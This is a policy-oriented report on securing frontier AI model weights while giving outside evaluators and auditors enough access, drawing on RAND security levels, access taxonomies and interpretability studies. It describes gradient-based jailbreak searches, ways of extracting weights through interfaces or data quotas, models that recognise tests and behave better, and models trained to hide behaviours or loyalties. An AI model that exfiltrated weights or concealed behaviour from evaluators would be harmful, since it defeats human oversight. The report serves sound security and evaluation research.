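# Securing frontier AI models while letting outsiders test them

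## What is being protected, who wants access, and what the terms mean

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. The companies that build them mostly keep them closed, so customers can send prompts and receive answers, but the model itself stays on the developer's servers, and security teams work to keep it there. Outside testers, auditors and governments want to know what a model can do and whether its safeguards hold, which they often cannot learn from its answers alone. But anything more that a developer gives them access to could leak.

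One example of the conflict is a May 2026 request from Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, and AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing. In Apollo's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), they asked developers to let outside evaluators read a model's intermediate activations, the internal states it generates on the way to an output. Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and behave better. Their written reasoning does not always show that they have noticed, but their activations might.

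Suppose a developer receives such a request a month before a release. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) warns that access to activations and gradients (which show how changing each weight would alter the result) makes it easier to reverse-engineer a model, and perhaps even to recover its weights. If the security team refuses because of this risk, the company releases the model on evidence that its own testers distrust. The team could instead agree on terms and provide the activations through an interface that doesn't hand over the weights. Apollo expects that isolated test environments could make this safe, but leaves the technical details to the research community, so the team may have to build the environment itself. Apollo has a stake in the decision because, by its own account, it runs pre-release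 tests for all the frontier developers.

### What a developer protects

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, focuses on weights because they are the product of all the expensive data, algorithms and computing that went into the model. The computing alone reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids these expenses and needs only the model's architecture, which he may be able to infer from the weights, and enough computing power to run it, which RAND estimated would cost under half a US cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words). He can then use the model without the developer's filters or monitoring. The developer cannot undo a leak, and RAND counted at least one leading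 model, arguably two, that had already leaked.

Training methods are a separate asset. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), also written for RAND, reports that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A rival who obtains such methods can save years of work. Methods are also harder to protect than weights. A frontier model's weights fill terabytes, which makes their transfer easier to notice, whereas a visitor may learn a valuable technique from a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen. Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators who work for several developers could unintentionally carry such knowledge from one to another.

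Unreleased models are sensitive partly because they may lack the public version's restraints. Testers often want a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests, because refusals hide what the model can do. A dishonest tester could use this version to plan a cyberattack. Details of the safeguards are also sensitive, because a safety filter's thresholds, or a collection of prompts that once got past it, would help attackers as well as evaluators find gaps.

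User data also needs protection. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists its theft, along with theft of a model, among the risks that an audit should cover. If user data is stolen, the loss falls on customers, who had no say in who was given access. Such data is of little use in testing a model's capabilities, so it is the easiest item on the list to withhold.

### Who is asking, and for what

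External evaluators test the model. METR, a non-profit, measures how far a model can carry out substantial tasks on its own. Apollo looks for scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that nobody intended, and Irregular, a commercial firm, focuses on cybersecurity. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a study for the British defence institute RUSI with support from Google, describes what evaluators look for: dangerous capabilities, tendencies such as deception, weak safeguards, and "human uplift", meaning the help a model gives to someone who intends harm. The access they need depends on the test. Testing capabilities requires a model with its filters off. Testing safeguards requires access to the filters themselves and some account of how they work. Testing for deception requires access to the model's reasoning and perhaps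 its activations.

Evaluators also have information to protect. A developer who sees the test questions in advance could train a model to pass the test. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) argue in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that work on access has concentrated on developers' security and overlooked that of evaluators.

An auditor checks a developer's claims and practices against a stated standard. As Brundage and colleagues use the term, an audit includes both verification, which establishes whether a specific claim is true, and evaluation, which measures the properties of a system or of the organisation behind it. Auditors therefore need evidence they can't get by prompting a model, including records of training and of safety decisions, figures on how the company allocates its computing power, and interviews with staff. Brundage and colleagues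 grade the confidence an audit can give on four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, and consider the upper two not yet feasible.

Academics and independent researchers usually have only the access that any customer can buy. They need deeper access, and they also need developers to keep older model versions available so that researchers can repeat experiments.

Government institutes test models before release under voluntary agreements. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to Hurel and colleagues. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), shifted its focus towards national security in 2025. Both tested OpenAI's GPT-5. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), no outside tester of that model had continuous access for more than three weeks, and the deepest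 access offered was an interface to a version without safety filters or without refusal training.

Regulators can demand information and access that other outsiders have to request. They need evidence that a company has met its legal duties, so they may need documents and test results more often than the model itself.

### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

An evaluator with black-box access sends prompts and reads the model's outputs, which sometimes include its written reasoning. For example, the evaluator might ask a helpful-only model for the steps of a cyberattack and have specialists score the replies. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (2025) compares black-box testing to doing biology without a microscope.

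Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internals. For example, testers may see log-probabilities, which record how likely the model is to write each possible next token. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in a thousand attempts, a black-box tester may need thousands of attempts to see it, while a tester with log-probabilities can estimate the chance directly. Log-probabilities can also reveal a model's size and parts of its architecture.

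White-box access lets an evaluator examine a model's weights, activations and gradients. The evaluator could build a probe, a small classifier that reads activations, to look for internal signs of lying when the model's text seems honest. A developer can provide this through structured access, a controlled interface that permits some operations but blocks copying, so the weights never leave the developer's servers.

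The boundaries between these terms are unsettled. Apollo treats reading activations as white-box access. Charnock and colleagues list viewing inner activations under grey-box access, but they omit it from the middle of their three access levels and put full access to activations in the top one. Hurel and colleagues use the same levels but allow access to selected activations in the middle one. A security team that agreed to "grey-box access" would therefore not know whether testers could see activations.

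### The taxonomy of Charnock and colleagues

Charnock and colleagues separate three aspects of access: model access, model information and time. Model access ranges from none before release, through black-box and grey-box, to white-box. Model information covers what the developer discloses about training data, the deployment set-up, internal test results and safety measures. Disclosure on each may be minimal, substantial or comprehensive. Time before release ranges from zero to more than 20 business days.

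Giving testers more access in one respect only partly makes up for giving them less in another. A tester with every document but only black-box access may still miss a backdoor, a hidden trigger for bad behaviour. A tester with one week will not get through much documentation. The paper combines these aspects of access into three levels, each of which includes the access granted at the level below.

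| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Queries before release; versions from different points in training; helpful-only version; written reasoning; filters on or off | Fine-tuning (further training) on the evaluator's data; control over how the model picks tokens; log-probabilities; filter responses | Full activations, gradients and raw token scores; fine-tuning towards an objective of the evaluator's choice; full access to filters |
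| Training data | Excluded sources; dual-use topics included; intended behaviour of the model; areas covered by fine-tuning and safety training | Nothing further | Detailed contents; methods of selection and safety precautions |
| Deployment set-up | System prompt (the developer's standing instructions); tools and permissions | Non-public tool and data connections; run-time settings | Design of the software that lets the model act as an agent |
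| Internal tests | Statements about results, including conflicting ones | Detailed methods | Full reports and transcripts; analysis of how well safeguards work |
| Safety measures | List of measures; design and performance of filters | Nothing further | Filter thresholds; safety training data; staff access rules |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
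| Suggested use | Minor updates, or models of low systemic risk | Significant jumps in capability | Step changes in capability, or releases that hinge on the result |
| Proposed match in the EU Code | "Best practice" | "The state of the art" | "More innovative" |

The last row refers to the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, whose signatories promise external evaluators "appropriate" access. The Code does not define "appropriate", but it offers three standards. "Best practice" is what model providers generally accept, "the state of the art" is the forefront of research and technology beyond that, and "more innovative" methods go further. Charnock and colleagues matched their levels to these terms by comparing the Code's text with the access developers had publicly reported granting. AL2, for example, counts as the state of the art because some developers had already allowed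 fine-tuning or shown log-probabilities.

The match is a proposal, and the paper acknowledges that it relies only on public information, that the Code can be read in other ways, and that a developer could meet "best practice" and still fall short of the Code. In the grid, AL1 stands for minimal information, yet it includes the design and performance of safety filters, which the paper elsewhere classes as substantial disclosure. The paper puts this information in AL1 because the Code expects evaluators to judge whether safeguards work.

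External testers have had less time than even the lowest access level calls for. That level's twenty business days amount to four working weeks, but GPT-5's testers had at most three weeks and the external evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about one. At the other end of the scale, where Apollo's request belongs, Charnock and colleagues knew of no external evaluator who had tried white-box methods on a closed model as of January 2026. They think developers could provide AL2 access today and that it is unlikely to pose significant security risks, which is hard to reconcile with their own warning that grey-box access can expose a model's architecture.

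### The security levels

RAND's scale measures something else, namely the strongest attacker that a developer's defences could probably stop.

- SL1 stops amateurs.
- SL2 stops most professional attackers who act opportunistically, with moderate effort or no particular target.
- SL3 stops cybercrime syndicates and insiders, such as disgruntled employees.
- SL4 stops most standard operations by the leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies.
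- SL5 could plausibly stop most of the top-priority operations of the most capable states.

RAND judged SL5 unattainable in 2024. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) has since provided a draft standard for that level, which addresses attackers whose expertise is years ahead of public knowledge. SL3 is the key threshold for outside testing because it is the first level that defends against people with legitimate access, and to a security team, an evaluator with a login looks much like an insider.

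### Five views

Some people would admit very few outsiders. Several experts RAND interviewed said that model weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with authorised access falls drastically, perhaps to the low tens, though others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. Apollo and other evaluators want deep access because they think shallow tests miss the behaviour that matters most. Others would leave the most sensitive tests to government staff with security clearance. Advocates of broad access would let in many more academics and independent researchers, and fear that restricting access to a few people concentrates power and stifles critical work. Engineers of controlled access hope to reduce the conflict between security and outside testing with interfaces, secure rooms and protected hardware that let outsiders test a model without receiving a copy.

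Part of the dispute is about facts: whether tighter security has reduced what outsiders can see, whether evaluators add much to the risk of theft given how many employees already have access, and whether confidential computing, which processes data in hardware-protected memory that even the machine's operator can't access, can handle a frontier-size model. The rest is about power. OpenAI supports outside assessors in publishing their work, but only after a review for confidentiality and accuracy, and critics can ask who should control that review. Regulators may be able to settle some of these disputes by imposing requirements, depending on what the law lets them demand.

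## The case for letting very few outsiders in

People who want to admit very few outsiders point out that there are many ways to steal a model. RAND listed 38 of them in nine categories. Some are ordinary hacking, such as exploiting faulty software or stealing passwords. Others involve breaking into a building, tampering with equipment before it arrives, picking up the electronic emissions of an isolated computer, or recruiting someone who already has access. Strong defenses against one kind of attack don't make up for weak defenses against another, so a company with excellent software security can still lose its model's weights through a bribed employee or a forgotten copy on a poorly protected server. An outside evaluator brings in more people, more laptops and another employer, which an attacker could target and the developer's security team doesn't control.

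Recruitment is the attack most relevant to evaluators. RAND points out that a foreign spy can hide who he works for and choose a cover story that suits his target's beliefs. Its examples are a target who thinks the company should be more open and one who thinks AI is advancing too fast. Someone who tests models for safety may well hold both beliefs. A hostile state can also work through institutions, for instance by having an investor propose a partnership that gives another organisation legitimate access.

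RAND found real cases of most of these attacks, and the experts it interviewed broadly agreed that insiders were a serious risk. Its evidence is less helpful for judging how much risk one more evaluator adds, because the experts rated each attack against an average technology company with SL1 defences, and their ratings varied widely for human recruitment and physical intrusion. In at least one recent case, according to the newsletter *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an unauthorised group reportedly used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview model in April 2026.

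People who hold this view also expect the stakes to rise. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* says a safe future "routes through strong security and containment of frontier AI development". The group it describes, which is behind the draft SL5 standard, is preparing for models that can do AI research, because a thief could use such a model to build its successor. In IFP's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, the first author of RAND's report, calls for a national effort to reach SL5, partly because AI will help attackers who have fewer resources than a state.

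### What the security measures take from evaluators

RAND's levels are cumulative. SL3 allows only a few centrally managed copies of the weights, and a new copy needs approval from several people, including a senior executive. Authorised staff reach the weights only through software that makes copying difficult. SL4 moves critical protections into hardware, including a limit on how fast data can leave. At SL5, weights that aren't in production use sit on a completely isolated network, and nobody enters unsupervised. RAND designed these measures to stop theft, but most of them also remove something an evaluator may need.

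| Measure | Where it appears | What an evaluator may need | Possible compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few copies of the weights | SL3 | A copy to run elsewhere; old versions for repeat tests | Testing on the developer's servers |
| Few authorised people | SL3 | Specialists from several fields | Access to an interface but not to the weights |
| Restricted interfaces | SL3 | Activations; training towards a goal of the evaluator's choice | Functions that the security team has reviewed |
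| Query limits and blocking of malicious prompts | SL3 | Thousands of attempts at harmful requests | A separate allowance for testers |
| Caps on outgoing data | One option at SL3; in hardware at SL4 | Activations to analyse elsewhere | Analysis inside, with only results leaving |
| Insider vetting | SL3; much stricter in the SL5 draft | Foreign staff; a quick start; freedom to work for several developers | Government help with checks |
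| Network isolation | One option at SL3; required at SL5 | Remote testing | Visits under escort |
| Screening of incoming data | SL5 draft | Secret test questions; prompts that attack the model | None in the draft |

Some of these conflicts are mild. An evaluator who only sends prompts needs no copy of the weights, and at SL3, RAND accepts an interface that takes in text and returns text or token scores. The experts who wanted to cut access to the low tens of people meant authorised access to the weights. RAND thinks better interfaces can ease much of the trade-off between security and productivity.

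The rules on interfaces restrict white-box testing the most. RAND suggests two functions for trusted researchers who want to train a model further. One accepts an input in numerical form and returns the output of the model's final layer. The other accepts gradients at the final layer and returns gradients at the input. Neither returns the activations in between, which Apollo asked developers to share.

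RAND also warns that functions that look harmless can let a user extract the weights. A user who can read one weight at a time can repeat the request until he has them all. He can also extract them if he can run the model with any scoring rule he likes and see the score. AL3, the deepest of the three access levels, comes close to allowing this because it includes fine-tuning towards an objective of the evaluator's choice. A security team that granted that access would have to restrict either the objectives the evaluator can choose or the results he sees.

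RAND's alternative is to let authorised users run any code they like but cap the amount of data that leaves the system, for example at less than 1% of the size of the weights per year. It also suggests giving each approved researcher a quota of 1 gigabyte a month, with perhaps 50 accounts in total. For a one-terabyte model, a single full quota would exceed that cap, since it comes to 12 gigabytes a year and 1% is only 10. The number of accounts matters a great deal on these figures, because one account would need about 83 years to remove the whole model, while fifty working together would need 20 months. RAND advises developers to assume that a model's effective size is at most a tenth of its actual size, which cuts the 20 months to two or less.

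The same cap limits what an honest evaluator can take away. Suppose a model has 100 layers and uses 10,000 two-byte numbers to represent each token at each layer. It generates 2 megabytes of activations per token, so a month's quota covers about 500 tokens, or fewer than 400 words. The evaluator would have to analyse the activations inside the secure environment and take out only the results, which is feasible for a probe that outputs one number per answer. RAND's experts argued heatedly about such caps. Some thought them extremely useful and cheap, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work.

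### The draft standard for SL5

RAND thought in 2024 that SL5 would probably require help from the national security community. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) argues that private companies cannot reach SL5 alone, because it requires isolated facilities at secure locations and counterintelligence support against foreign infiltration. The SL5 Task Force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

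The draft by Thiergart and colleagues describes a network with no external connections, mainly for models that a company uses internally for AI research. Within it, "weight enclaves" hold the weights and every system that has to read them. Interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, would take place inside these enclaves, where only tested and signed code may run and interactive coding is forbidden. A researcher who noticed something odd in a model's activations would have to submit any follow-up code for testing and wait before running it.

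An evaluator could not connect from her own office, because the network may extend only to sites that meet the same standard as the main facility, with shielded rooms and no wireless devices. Anyone without the highest of five clearance levels needs a constant escort who holds it. Vetting includes a disclosure form modelled on the one the US government uses for security clearances, and the top two levels add interviews with the applicant and with references. From the third level up, staff must report foreign contacts and accept limits on other employment. If developers applied the employment limits to outside testers, an organisation such as Apollo, which tests models for several developers, might have to assign separate staff to each.

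Foreign evaluators face a further obstacle because the draft leaves open how to screen people who are not US citizens, so it is unclear how a tester from the UK's AISI would qualify. US policy could settle this first. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites a report by The Information that US officials had floated barring foreign employees of American labs from frontier models, but industry objections kept the idea out of a June 2026 executive order. A presidential memorandum that month listed help with vetting as something the government could offer AI companies.

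Screening incoming data creates the least obvious conflict. Developers must hold all external data, explicitly including evaluation data, in a separate area and check it for poisoned training data, jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards) and other hostile content. But a good test of safeguards consists largely of jailbreaks, which the filter would stop. The developer's staff might then read them, and the developer would keep samples for analysis, so an evaluator could not keep her questions secret even until the test began. The draft also suggests saving bandwidth by removing the model's written reasoning from its answers, although anyone testing for deception would want to read it.

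The draft has rules for vendors and outside hardware developers, but none for outside model evaluators. It is only version 0.1 and covers measures that take years to prepare, so later versions may add rules for evaluators. But Thiergart and colleagues stress that companies cannot retrofit these measures at short notice. A company that meanwhile plans its buildings and hardware without evaluators in mind may have nowhere to put them.

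### Trade secrets, staff time and rivals

Developers also have commercial reasons for caution. Evaluators who work for several companies may carry trade secrets from one to another. Restricted interfaces do little to prevent this because, according to RAND's later report on algorithmic insights, valuable techniques are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's expertise. The worry is reasonable, but it applies at least as much to employees who change jobs, and they usually know more.

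The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, sees outside assessment as a complement to internal testing, not a replacement, because a company's own teams know its systems best. It says outsiders can confirm the company's results, challenge them with different methods, or supply expertise the company lacks, for instance on biological weapons. It recommends giving them only the information they need, and only after they show that they can protect it. The Forum also warns that repeating a full set of tests takes a lot of time and computing power and may expose confidential techniques, and that few organisations can do the work to a high standard.

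This argument supports limiting access, and the Forum's own evidence is a reason not to refuse it. The Forum reports that outsiders who repeat a company's tests often find subtle but important problems, such as biased scoring or results that change with small changes in wording. Its approach still lets developers decide when to bring in outsiders and how much to show them, and its members are the companies being tested. The "minimum necessary" access is also hard to set in advance. A security team can work out what a planned test requires, but an evaluator may not know what else she needs until she sees the first results.

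### Security claims need outside checks

A developer that let no outsiders in could not show them that it was secure. Outsiders already have to rely on estimates. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) stated that no company met SL3. *Closing the AI Security Gap* put the leading companies at roughly that level in 2026. Security may have improved, or one of the estimates may be wrong. In *Security*, a talk from May 2025, a co-lead of the SL5 Task Force could offer only a personal estimate, because such information is "of course not publicly stated anywhere".

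Companies can't safely publish the details behind their security claims, because attackers would read them too. Brundage and colleagues therefore include security claims in the audits they propose, so that an auditor can check the claims against confidential evidence.

Some of the strongest support for outside checks comes from people who put security first. *AI Security Priorities* argues that companies have too little incentive to invest in SL5, because each extra layer costs more while much of the benefit goes to society. Such a company also has a motive to overstate how secure it is. RAND requires outside scrutiny from SL2 onwards: an accredited third party must review the system and try to break into it before the company can consider it secure. SL3 adds an elite external team with substantial funding and access to the system's design and code. Each level includes the requirements of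 those below it, so a company that let no outsiders in could not reach SL2 or any higher level.

The SL5 draft is weaker on facility certification because it lets a company's own chief security officer or site manager certify that its facilities meet the standard. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether this gives meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation.

A defender of tight security can accept the need for outside checks but argue that a few vetted security testers are enough. These testers attack the servers, the buildings and the staff's habits. They don't need to question the model at length or read its activations, so a company could vet a handful of them thoroughly and turn everyone else away. This argument is largely convincing for checks on security, if the testers can report to someone other than the company that pays them.

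The case for letting very few outsiders in does not cover the decision about which models need protection. The weight enclaves in the SL5 draft are for models that pass certain capability thresholds, which the company sets itself. If the company's tests underestimate a model, perhaps because the model detects that it is being tested, the company may leave it outside the enclaves. A security tester could then find that every security control works and still miss the mistake, because finding it requires testing the model.

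## The case for deep access: what API testing misses

A company relies partly on its own tests to decide how closely to guard a model. Outsiders who want to check those tests usually have to use an API, the interface that customers' software uses to send prompts and receive answers. Supporters of deep access agree that API testing finds real problems, but they object to what people conclude when it finds none.

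### The argument of Casper and colleagues

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) was the first paper to set out the full case for deep access. A tester can prove that a failure exists by finding one harmful answer, but can't rule out failures, however many harmless answers they collect, without making assumptions about the prompts nobody tried. There are far too many possible prompts to try them all, so testers have to guess which ones matter.

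Deeper access lets testers use a model's gradients, which show which changes to a prompt would push the model towards a harmful answer. Software can then search for jailbreaks systematically. According to Casper and colleagues, several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from such searches. Researchers ran the searches on open models, whose gradients anyone can compute, and the resulting prompts also worked on the closed models. Attackers can do the same, so evaluators who only send their own prompts through the API may have weaker tools than the attackers they are trying to anticipate.

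Activations can sometimes provide evidence that a behaviour is absent. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model adapts its answers to users' politics. With only API access, she can collect conversations and look for signs of it. With activations, she can also train a classifier to distinguish liberal users from conservative ones. If the classifier fails, the model probably doesn't represent the difference. But a capable model will almost certainly represent what users have just said about themselves, so this classifier would seldom fail.

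The paper reviews existing experiments and reports no new ones. Three of its authors worked at Apollo, which has an interest in the answer, and its joint first author, Stephen Casper, also co-wrote the papers by Charnock and colleagues and Brundage and colleagues. The agreement among these papers is therefore weaker evidence than if separate groups had written them.

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, give black-box access more credit. They consider it the minimum an auditor needs and say that it carries less risk than deeper access, works on any model and shows how the system actually behaves. But it shows this only for the queries the auditor tried, and only if customers get the same system. Brundage and colleagues warn that developers keep many versions of a model, so an audit can be right about the flagship product and miss a riskier version used inside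 the company.

### A behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 queries

A clean test doesn't rule out rare misbehavior. If a model misbehaves on one query in 10,000, the chance that 10,000 independent queries all miss the problem is 0.9999^10,000, or about 37%.

A tester who has seen no failures in *n* queries can also calculate an upper limit on the true failure rate. At 95% confidence, the limit is the rate *p* at which *n* queries would have only a 5% chance of producing no failures, so (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for small rates *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

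| Queries with no failure seen | Chance of missing a 1-in-10,000 behaviour | Highest rate still plausible (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 90% | 3 in 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 37% | 3 in 10,000 |
| 30,000 | 5% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.005% | 3 in 100,000 |

After 10,000 test queries without a failure, a failure rate of 3 in 10,000 is still plausible. If customers send a million similar queries a day, that could mean 300 failures daily. The gap between test and deployment volume is often larger. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) notes that test sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day.

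The arithmetic also holds only if test queries resemble real ones and the model behaves the same way in both settings. If the model can detect that it is being tested, a million clean answers show only how it behaves in tests.

Token probabilities can tighten the estimate without more queries. A model writes one token at a time, so the chance of a particular answer is the product of the chances of its tokens. Suppose a harmful answer has five tokens, with probabilities of 0.01, 0.1, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5. The chance of that answer is 0.0001, or one in 10,000. A tester who can see token probabilities gets this figure from a single pass through the model. With sampling alone, it would take about 30,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing the answer once. The figure covers one exact wording, so the chance of some harmful answer to that query is at least as high.

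This works when a known query occasionally gets a bad answer. It is harder when the danger is a rare query the tester hasn't thought of. Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, calculated the probability of a harmful answer for each query in a test set, took the ten highest values and extrapolated from them to a much larger number of queries. When they used 900 queries to predict the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse fell within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, the share was 72%, and about a third of the forecasts were too low.

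Such a forecast depends on the dangerous queries being more extreme versions of those in the test. But ordinary queries may give no hint of a backdoor. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) derives a minimum error for testers in this position, even if they adapt each question to earlier answers. The limits apply when the number of queries multiplied by the frequency of the risky context is around one or less, as it is with 10,000 queries and a one-in-10,000 trigger. The paper also calculates how many samples a white-box probe would need to escape these limits, assuming the probe works.

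### What changing a model reveals

Prompting can also miss knowledge that training has suppressed. Che, Casper and colleagues tested this on Llama-3-8B, a small open model, in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025). They made 64 versions of the model using eight methods of "unlearning", which is training meant to remove specific knowledge, in this case of hazardous biology. They added one version released by another group, then tried to bring the knowledge back in these 65 models with five prompting methods and six methods that altered the models' activations or weights.

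The prompting results made the unlearning look far more successful than it was. The original model answered 70% of the test questions correctly. After it was treated with the unlearning method that scored best overall, it answered 26% correctly, close to guessing. The best prompting method raised this only to 28%, but the best method of changing the model raised it to 66%. Fine-tuning was especially effective and needed no more than 16 training steps. The better of two fine-tuning methods matched or beat the best prompting method on 64 of the 65 models, and matched or beat a private prompting method from the UK's AISI, which most of the team could not see, on 60.

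Customers of a closed model usually can't change its weights in this way, so the 66% overstates what they could get from the model today. But a developer can't test against prompting methods invented after the release, and Che and colleagues argue that fine-tuning gives a cautious estimate of what those methods might achieve. Fine-tuning also indicates what a thief could recover from stolen weights. Since all the models came from one small original, the gap may be larger or smaller for frontier models.

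The result supports asking for fine-tuning access, which is narrower than full white-box access. A developer can run an evaluator's fine-tuning on its own servers, and AL2 already includes this kind of access.

### How much access is enough

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (November 2026), Goyal, Cen and Ho measured how much each extra piece of access helps. They trained probes to carry out three audit tasks. For each task, they varied how much of the model the probe could see, how many queries it had to learn from, and the size of the probe. They compared the results to see whether more of one resource could make up for less of another.

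| Task | Models audited | What helped most | What access added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups of people | 1,650 small classifiers | More queries and larger probes, each of which cut the error by up to 0.10 | Cut the error by 0.01 to 0.03 |
| Detect a developer who reports the model's response to a different input | 1,500 small classifiers | Access | Raised the score from 0.50 by 0.08 with the raw output score, 0.06 with the last hidden layer and 0.05 with the first |
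| Detect lies | Four open language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters | Access to one layer | Raised the score by 0.13 with the layer nearest the output and by 0.01 or less with each further layer |

Each score in the last two rows is the probability that a probe ranks a random lie, or a random manipulated response, above a random honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

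For lie detection, extra data did not make up for missing access. Probes trained on 3,000 transcripts without access to the model's internals scored 0.90 on average, while those trained on only 100 transcripts with one layer of activations scored 0.92. With both 3,000 transcripts and one layer, they scored 0.98. Results also varied between models. Probes given only the text of the replies scored 0.91 on one model and 0.78 on another, so a rule about access that suits one model may not suit another.

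These results should interest security teams because most of the benefit came from the layer nearest the output, and one of the interfaces RAND suggested for trusted researchers already returns the final layer's output. The probes also needed very little data per reply. Goyal and colleagues averaged each layer's activations over the whole reply and compressed them to 256 numbers, or about half a kilobyte at two bytes each. At that size, even RAND's quota of 1 gigabyte a month would allow about two million replies.

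Such a probe might still miss the lies that matter. With the most data and full access, the probes scored 0.99 on the type of lie they were trained on but only 0.67 on new types, and for one type, more access made them worse. The lies in the training data came from models instructed to deceive, so the probes may have partly learned to recognise the effect of those instructions. A model hiding a goal of its own would have no such instructions.

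### The four assurance levels

An auditor needs more than access to the model before she can vouch for a company. Brundage and colleagues therefore base their AI Assurance Levels on how much an audit could still have missed, and specify the access each level requires. Each level includes the access granted at the level below. They call their cost estimates very uncertain.

| Level | Access to models and systems | Access to the company | What the audit could still miss | Time and estimated cost |
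|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | API access to several versions; written reasoning; raw token scores; filters on or off | Written statements, including on training; interviews with key staff | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Grey-box access to key systems; removal of all safeguards; samples of training and test logs; records of computing use | Safety documents; decision records; past incidents; some training data; interviews across departments | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud | Months; $1 million or more |
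| AAL-3, high | White-box access to all models; training data; detailed logs; continuous monitoring | Authority to examine any system, process or decision | Extremely sophisticated deception; compromised hardware | Several years; several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Tamper-evident logs throughout; hardware checks; inspection of weights and deployment settings | Several independent teams with full access; inspections at short notice | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of | Continuous; several million dollars a year |

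The paper recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026, it described AAL-1 as achievable and projected that AAL-2 would be achievable by mid-2026 if companies invested in it. It said only that AAL-3 might become achievable in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027.

Even AAL-1 gives testers much more than a customer account does, including earlier versions of the model and the ability to switch off filters. Researchers also disagree about what counts as deep access. Brundage and colleagues list raw token scores under black-box access, at their lowest level, whereas Charnock and colleagues reserve them for AL3, their highest.

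Auditors first get full white-box access at AAL-3, which is also the first level at which the paper expects them to catch most deliberate concealment by the company. At AAL-1 they take the company's statements largely on trust. At AAL-2 they repeat some of its tests and check that the model they examined is the one customers use, but they still assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them. AAL-2 may therefore satisfy a regulator who trusts a company's honesty and doubts only its competence, but a regulator who suspects fraud would need a higher level, which the paper says nobody can yet carry out.

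### Whether evaluators could use deeper access

Sceptics doubt that the tools for reading a model's internals are good enough to justify the risk. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence for this view in *AuditBench*. They trained each of 56 versions of an open model to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country, and not to disclose it. An AI agent then investigated every version with different sets of tools and gave up to ten guesses about its hidden behaviour.

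With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. It did best with black-box tools that used a second model to write many varied prompts, succeeding 52% to 58% of the time. White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on one group of models that were easier to audit, but on harder ones they made little difference or lowered it. One tool, which altered activations to make the model more honest, cut the overall success rate to 22.3%.

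The problem was partly the agent. Sheshadri and colleagues found that it often didn't use a helpful tool, missed the relevant clue in the tool's output, or failed to draw the right conclusion from that clue. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, and a stronger model or a human specialist might get more from the same activations. But evaluators who ask for activations today should be able to name the tool they plan to use and show that it has worked on a comparable model.

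*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research for AI safety, accepts that black-box methods perform well in practice. But it argues that they can't show why a safeguard failed, and that relying on them alone discourages work on better tools. This supports giving researchers long-term access. The argument matters less for a test shortly before a release, because the developer's own staff can look for the cause once an outsider has found the failure.

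The objection also doesn't weaken the case for fine-tuning. Che and colleagues recovered the knowledge by changing the models and asking the questions again, which didn't require understanding the models' internals.

### Unfiltered models and written reasoning

Evaluators might get most of the benefit from a helpful-only model that shows its written reasoning, without seeing any activations. This is largely true for tests of dangerous capabilities, and Brundage and colleagues themselves say that auditors need versions without safeguards to judge how bad the risks could be. The *AuditBench* results also support this, although its best tools could do more than an ordinary chat allows, such as write the start of the model's reply and have the model continue it.

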